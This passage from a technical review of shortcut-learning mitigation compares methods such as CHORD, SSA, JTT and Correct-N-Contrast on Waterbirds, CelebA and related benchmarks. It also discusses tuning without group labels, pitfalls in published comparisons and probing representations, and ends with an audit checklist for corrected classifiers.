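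Without group labels, CHORD's worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.1% on CelebA, 75.3% on MultiNLI and 80.5% on CivilComments. On CelebA, the original view alone gave 84.3%. Adding the other views but weighting all the selected images equally gave 86.8%, so both the views and the weights contributed to the 89.1%. When the researchers replaced the six pretrained networks' splits with random ones of the same size, accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the other networks provide useful evidence but can do harm if all their splits are bad.

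The test in step 4 limits that harm. In a separate experiment with one additional view, a completely random split gave 77.1% without the test and 83.4% with it. But requiring an image to be an outlier in the original representation also preserves blind spots. In the watermark example, a waterbird that the original representation places close to the other watermarked birds could never become a candidate, regardless of the other networks' results. CHORD also needs the frozen representation to contain the core feature.

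The researchers also swapped the roles of hair colour and gender in CelebA. Without retuning, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy for predicting gender from 87.2% to 96.0%, so the method is not tied to one shortcut. Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies, because the labels changed along with the roles.

#### A few group labels

The most direct way to supply the missing knowledge is to have a person label the shortcut in some images. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) trains a network to predict the shortcut, using those labels and the network's own confident predictions on unlabelled images. To counter confirmation bias, SSA sets a separate confidence threshold for each group, so that training uses roughly equal numbers of images from each. In the test with eight labelled blond men, this raised the accuracy of the predicted gender labels for blond men from 67.8% to 75.7%. SSA also splits the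 unlabelled data so that it makes its final predictions on images it has not trained on. A second model is then trained with group DRO on the predicted groups.

The table compares the worst-group accuracy of SSA and JTT with different fractions of the validation set's labels. JTT uses the same labelled images as SSA, but only to choose its settings.

| Labels used | Waterbirds: SSA | Waterbirds: JTT | CelebA: SSA | CelebA: JTT |
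|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 86.9% | 90.0% | 81.1% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 76.0% | 86.7% | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, 5% is about 60 images, so if any labels are available, it is better to learn from them than to use them only for tuning. The predicted labels also work in a contrastive loss. With SSA's labels from the full validation set, Correct-N-Contrast reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 87.6% on CelebA, compared with 90.0% and 87.4% with the true labels.

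Labels identify which feature is the shortcut, but only for shortcuts somebody has thought of. On UrbanCars, Li and colleagues trained group DRO with perfect labels for the background alone. Compared with ordinary training, the accuracy drop for unusual backgrounds shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop for unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 26.9. With labels for the object alone, the drop for unusual objects almost disappeared, but the drop for unusual backgrounds more than doubled to 31.4. Both drops became smaller than with ordinary training only when group DRO used both sets of labels.

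## Choosing settings and testing whether the shortcut is gone

Most methods that train without group labels still use them on a validation set to choose the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by also choosing the settings with the highest average accuracy. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds: tuned for average | Waterbirds: tuned for worst group | CelebA: tuned for average | CelebA: tuned for worst group |
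|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy, every method has lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary training tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. So these methods still depend on group labels for tuning.

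Average accuracy is a poor basis for choosing settings because the exceptions have so little weight in it. If 95% of validation images match the shortcut, a model that gains 20 points on the exceptions and loses 2 points on the rest has a lower average. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for the average typically led to weaker weight decay and longer training, both of which make it easier for JTT's first model to memorise the exceptions.

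The labelled validation set can be small. In the comparison with Spread Spurious Attribute, JTT did as well with 119 labelled images on Waterbirds and 993 on CelebA as with the full sets, but it fell to 76.0% with about 60 on Waterbirds. (The caption of Liu and colleagues' table places this drop on CelebA, but the numbers and the main text show it was on Waterbirds.) Sixty images would include about seven waterbirds on land, so each one changes that group's accuracy by about 15 points. But tuning still worked with the 993 CelebA images, which would include only about nine blond men, so these results don't establish a minimum number of labels.

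### Tuning with class labels only

Worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, is a substitute for worst-group accuracy that needs no group labels. For example, it could be the accuracy on all waterbirds, regardless of background. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared it with other rules for deciding when to stop training, using many methods and 12 datasets. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping when worst-group test accuracy was highest.

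| Stop at the highest | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | CheXpert | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 1.3 | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Average accuracy | 7.2 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 30.9 | 10.2 |

The difference between Waterbirds and CelebA probably comes from their validation sets. Half of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds validation set are on land, so a 35-point drop on those images lowers the accuracy for all waterbirds by 17.5 points. Only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set are men, so the same drop for blond men lowers the accuracy for all blond people by about 2 points. A shortcut can therefore remain but barely lower worst-class accuracy when exceptions to it are rare.

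Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy also doesn't work well for every method. When Yang and colleagues chose all the settings this way, JTT scored 48.3% on CelebA, below ordinary training at 57.6% and far below sampling the classes equally, at 74.1%. JTT may have been at a disadvantage because the search trained its first model for at least 6,000 updates, which is more than two passes through CelebA, whereas Liu and colleagues' best setting was one pass.

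Zheng and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy for model selection in their 2025 ShortcutProbe comparison, where JTT scored 40.6% on CelebA and ordinary training scored 45.6%. They write that they used the settings recommended in each baseline's original paper. But their JTT score on CelebA matches Liu and colleagues' result when tuned for average accuracy, while their JTT score on Waterbirds, 86.7%, matches the result tuned with group labels. This could be a coincidence, since Zheng and colleagues report variation over three runs. If they took the numbers from the earlier paper, JTT was tuned with group labels on Waterbirds but not on CelebA.

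### Reading published comparisons

Ordinary training has very different scores on Waterbirds in different papers.

| Paper | Ordinary training | Proposed method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-N-Contrast | 62.6% | 88.5% | 25.9 points |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 86.7% | 14.1 points |
| ShortcutProbe | 80.3% | 90.8% | 10.5 points |

The baselines differ by 17.7 points, while the proposed methods differ by only 4.1, and the most accurate method has the smallest gain. A gain over ordinary training is therefore meaningful only if the researchers tuned the baseline as carefully as their own method, and gains from different papers are not comparable.

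Average accuracy has a similar problem on Waterbirds, because the training and test sets contain different shares of each group. Liu and colleagues' ordinary model was correct on 99.3% of landbirds on land, 96.3% of waterbirds on water, 73.3% of landbirds on water and 72.6% of waterbirds on land. The published average of 97.3% weights these accuracies by the training shares, and it falls to 85.9% if they are weighted by the test shares.

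Tables can also mislead readers about which methods used group labels. *Let Samples Speak* lists JTT and Correct-N-Contrast as using no group labels for validation, but the scores it reports for them are ones their developers got by tuning with group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* lists both correctly.

But that paper's table for coloured MNIST combines results from different experiments, which makes Correct-N-Contrast appear almost 19 points better than group DRO (77.4% against 58.7%). The 77.4% comes from Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, where group DRO scored slightly higher, at 78.5%.

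### Recent results

The table compares worst-group accuracy for four methods from 2025 and 2026 whose developers report using no group labels for training or tuning. NSF is the method from *Let Samples Speak*, CHORD combines several networks' representations, and data selection is Fazla and Hashemi's method of training on a chosen 10% of the images. The numbers after ± are standard deviations over three runs for ShortcutProbe and data selection, and ten for NSF.

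| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | 90.8% ± 0.6 | 83.4% ± 0.9 | 74.3% ± 0.7 | 79.9% ± 0.6 |
| NSF (2025) | 91.1% ± 0.6 | 84.3% ± 0.5 | 73.1% ± 0.1 | 79.5% ± 0.2 |
| CHORD (2026) | 93.1% | 89.1% | 75.3% | 80.5% |
| Data selection (2026) | 91.9% ± 0.4 | – | – | – |

These scores are close to those of older methods that use group labels. However, the methods did not all learn from the same data. ShortcutProbe and NSF also learn from validation images, which have balanced backgrounds in Waterbirds, while data selection trains its classifier only on images from the biased training set.

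The small differences between methods mean little. CelebA's test set has 180 images of blond men, so if they are the worst group, NSF's lead of 0.9 points over ShortcutProbe amounts to fewer than two images. At an accuracy of about 84%, the margin of error for a group this size is about 5 points either way. The standard deviations don't include this uncertainty because every run uses the same test images.

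Fazla and Hashemi also ran group DRO and DFR on MetaShift and UrbanCars, with three runs each. On MetaShift, group DRO scored 74.1% and DFR 75.2%, compared with 73.2% for class balancing and 79.4% for data selection. Most of the standard deviations were between 2 and 3 points, so group DRO, DFR and class balancing are roughly equal there. The differences were clearer on UrbanCars, where class balancing scored 66.0%, group DRO 71.3%, DFR 77.5% and data selection 84.3%. Group DRO had the most label information of the four but came third on both datasets, so its score is not an upper limit for the other methods.

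### What the benchmarks measure

Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. One way to judge similarity is to measure how closely the shortcut is related to the class. Yang and colleagues use the normalised mutual information

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(A)+H(Y)}$$

where I(A;Y) is the information that the shortcut feature A gives about the class Y, and H measures how varied each of them is. The result is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.13 for MetaShift, 0.11 for CelebA, 0.04 for MultiNLI, 0.02 for CivilComments and below 0.001 for CheXpert.

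The CheXpert groups combine race and gender, which are almost unrelated to whether an X-ray shows a disease, so a higher worst-group score on CheXpert is weak evidence that a method has removed a shortcut. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, sampling the classes equally raised worst-group accuracy on CheXpert from 41.7% to 74.3%, while JTT reached 60.4%. CheXpert may contain other shortcuts, such as medical devices, but scores on these groups don't measure reliance on them.

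Another of their tests is closer to the original problem of birds and backgrounds. They trained networks on ordinary photographs from nine broad classes, then tested them on versions with randomised backgrounds. Networks scored 76.8% with ordinary training, 77.0% with JTT and 70.1% with Learning from Failure, and no method in their main comparison scored above 78.2%. Without group labels for tuning, methods that learn from mistakes therefore gave no measurable protection against new backgrounds in this test.

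### The cost to everyone else

Worst-group accuracy can rise while a classifier makes more mistakes overall. On Waterbirds, Correct-N-Contrast's average accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 97.3% for ordinary training. If these averages reflect the training mix, the corrected model makes about 640 more mistakes per 10,000 images, and nearly all of the extra mistakes must be on birds in their usual surroundings. They may be worth accepting if birds in unusual surroundings matter more, or will be more common in use than in training.

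Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to have lower precision on their worst class. Precision is the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it. CelebA's test set has 2,660 blond people and 17,302 others. A model that correctly classifies 80% of the blond people and 98% of the others has a precision of 86% for "blond". If it instead correctly classifies 90% of both, its lowest class accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but its precision for "blond" falls to 58% because it labels 1,730 people with other hair colours as blond. In medical diagnosis, the equivalent would be many more false alarms.

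### Does the prediction still depend on the shortcut?

A model's predictions may depend little on a shortcut that its representation still contains, as with Correct-N-Contrast on CelebA. In *Let Samples Speak*, the corrected final layer also performed well on the uncorrected representation. Testing a model therefore requires checking separately whether its predictions depend on the shortcut and whether its representation still contains it.

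The simplest way to test the predictions is to compare accuracy between groups of the same class, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A large gap suggests that the background affects the predictions, but the birds on land might also be smaller or harder to recognise for other reasons.

Swapping backgrounds avoids this problem. The tester pastes the same bird onto a water scene and a land scene and counts how often the prediction changes. Pasting alone can confuse a classifier, so a second test should swap one water scene for another. If 12% of predictions change between water and land but 10% change between two water scenes, most of the changes come from the editing.

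A tester can also show the classifier only the background. Fazla and Hashemi did this with images of landbirds on land and found that, during ordinary training, the network's output for the background alone settled much faster than its output for the bird alone. A confident prediction from a picture of a forest with no bird is good evidence of a shortcut, although such pictures are unlike anything in the training data.

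Heat maps of the regions that influence a prediction are harder to interpret. In *Let Samples Speak*, the highlighted region for a CelebA model moves from the hair to the face after correction. This is an improvement if the task is to predict gender and hair colour is the shortcut, but not in the usual benchmark, where the task is to predict hair colour and gender is the shortcut.

### Does the representation still contain the shortcut?

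The usual test is a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the background from the network's representations, like the logistic regression Zhang and colleagues used. If the probe does well on new images, the representations contain the background in an easily accessible form.

The probe should be run on images with balanced groups. In the Waterbirds training set, a probe that detected only the type of bird would predict 95% of the backgrounds correctly, even if the representation did not encode the background.

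Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, used probes to test language models that other researchers' methods had made less reliant on known shortcuts. One test used MultiNLI, with word overlap as the shortcut instead of negation. Overlap can serve as a shortcut because a second sentence that uses only words from the first often follows from it. The probe had to predict whether a pair had this overlap, using equal numbers of pairs with and without it.

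Accuracy alone can overstate what a representation contains, since a probe can memorise its training examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression:

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

Here n is the number of examples, K is the number of possible answers, and L is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct answers with the probe's help. For 1,000 balanced yes-or-no answers, the numerator is 1,000 bits, so if L is 250 bits, the compression is 4. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well gets a lower compression.

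The table gives some of their results for word overlap. The last column shows accuracy on sentence pairs where the overlap points to the wrong answer. Both correction methods use a small language model as the biased first model.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
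| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

Both corrections made the model much more accurate on the exceptions, but they also made the shortcut easier to extract. Debiased focal loss multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_B)^γ, where p_B is the biased model's probability for the correct answer. Vandenhirtz and colleagues used the same form of weight for images. When Mendelson and Belinkov strengthened the correction by raising γ from 1 to 4, the shortcut became easier to extract.

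Greater robustness went with a more accessible shortcut in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, but each comparison covered only six to eight models. Some methods did not follow this pattern. On SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, two methods lowered compression for word overlap from 4.6 to just over 4 while improving accuracy on examples that the shortcut gets wrong. On Waterbirds, Correct-N-Contrast removed nearly all the measured information about the background, perhaps because its loss acts directly on the representation.

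A model may need to detect a shortcut to avoid being misled by it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, and a model that detects this overlap can then check the word order. Mendelson and Belinkov also point out that information about negation can be useful. So a probe that finds the shortcut in a model's representations doesn't prove that the model's predictions are biased. The probe's result matters more if someone plans to train a new final layer or fine-tune the network on biased data, which could make the model rely on the shortcut again.

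### An audit checklist

Someone checking a corrected classifier could proceed in this order:

1. **Name the features.** Write down which features define the class and which could be shortcuts. The training data cannot settle this, so ask someone who knows the subject.
2. **Label a sample.** Record the suspected shortcut for separate validation and test images. At 85% accuracy, 100 test images in a group give a margin of error of about 7 points, and 400 give about 3.5.
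3. **Train fair baselines.** Include ordinary training and class balancing, with the same network, data and number of settings tried. If the method learns from validation images, let the baselines use them too.
4. **Choose settings on the validation set.** Use worst-group accuracy if group labels are available and worst-class accuracy if not. Report which one and how many labels it required, and leave the test set until the end.
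5. **Repeat the whole procedure.** Use at least three random seeds, preferably more, and retrain the first model each time. With three runs and a standard deviation of 3 points, the average is still uncertain by about 1.7 points.
6. **Report every group.** Give the accuracy lost on majority groups as well as the gain on minority groups. Add each class's precision and the total number of mistakes expected in the mix of images where the classifier will be used.
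7. **Change only the shortcut.** Swap the background or its equivalent, count the changed predictions, and compare them with the changes from an irrelevant edit.
8. **Probe the representation.** Use balanced groups and new test images, and compare the result with an ordinary network and one with random weights. This step is most important if someone will reuse or retrain the network.
9. **Look for another shortcut.** Test images from a different source, such as another camera or hospital, and inspect the new mistakes. If they share a feature, add it to the list and repeat the audit from step 2.
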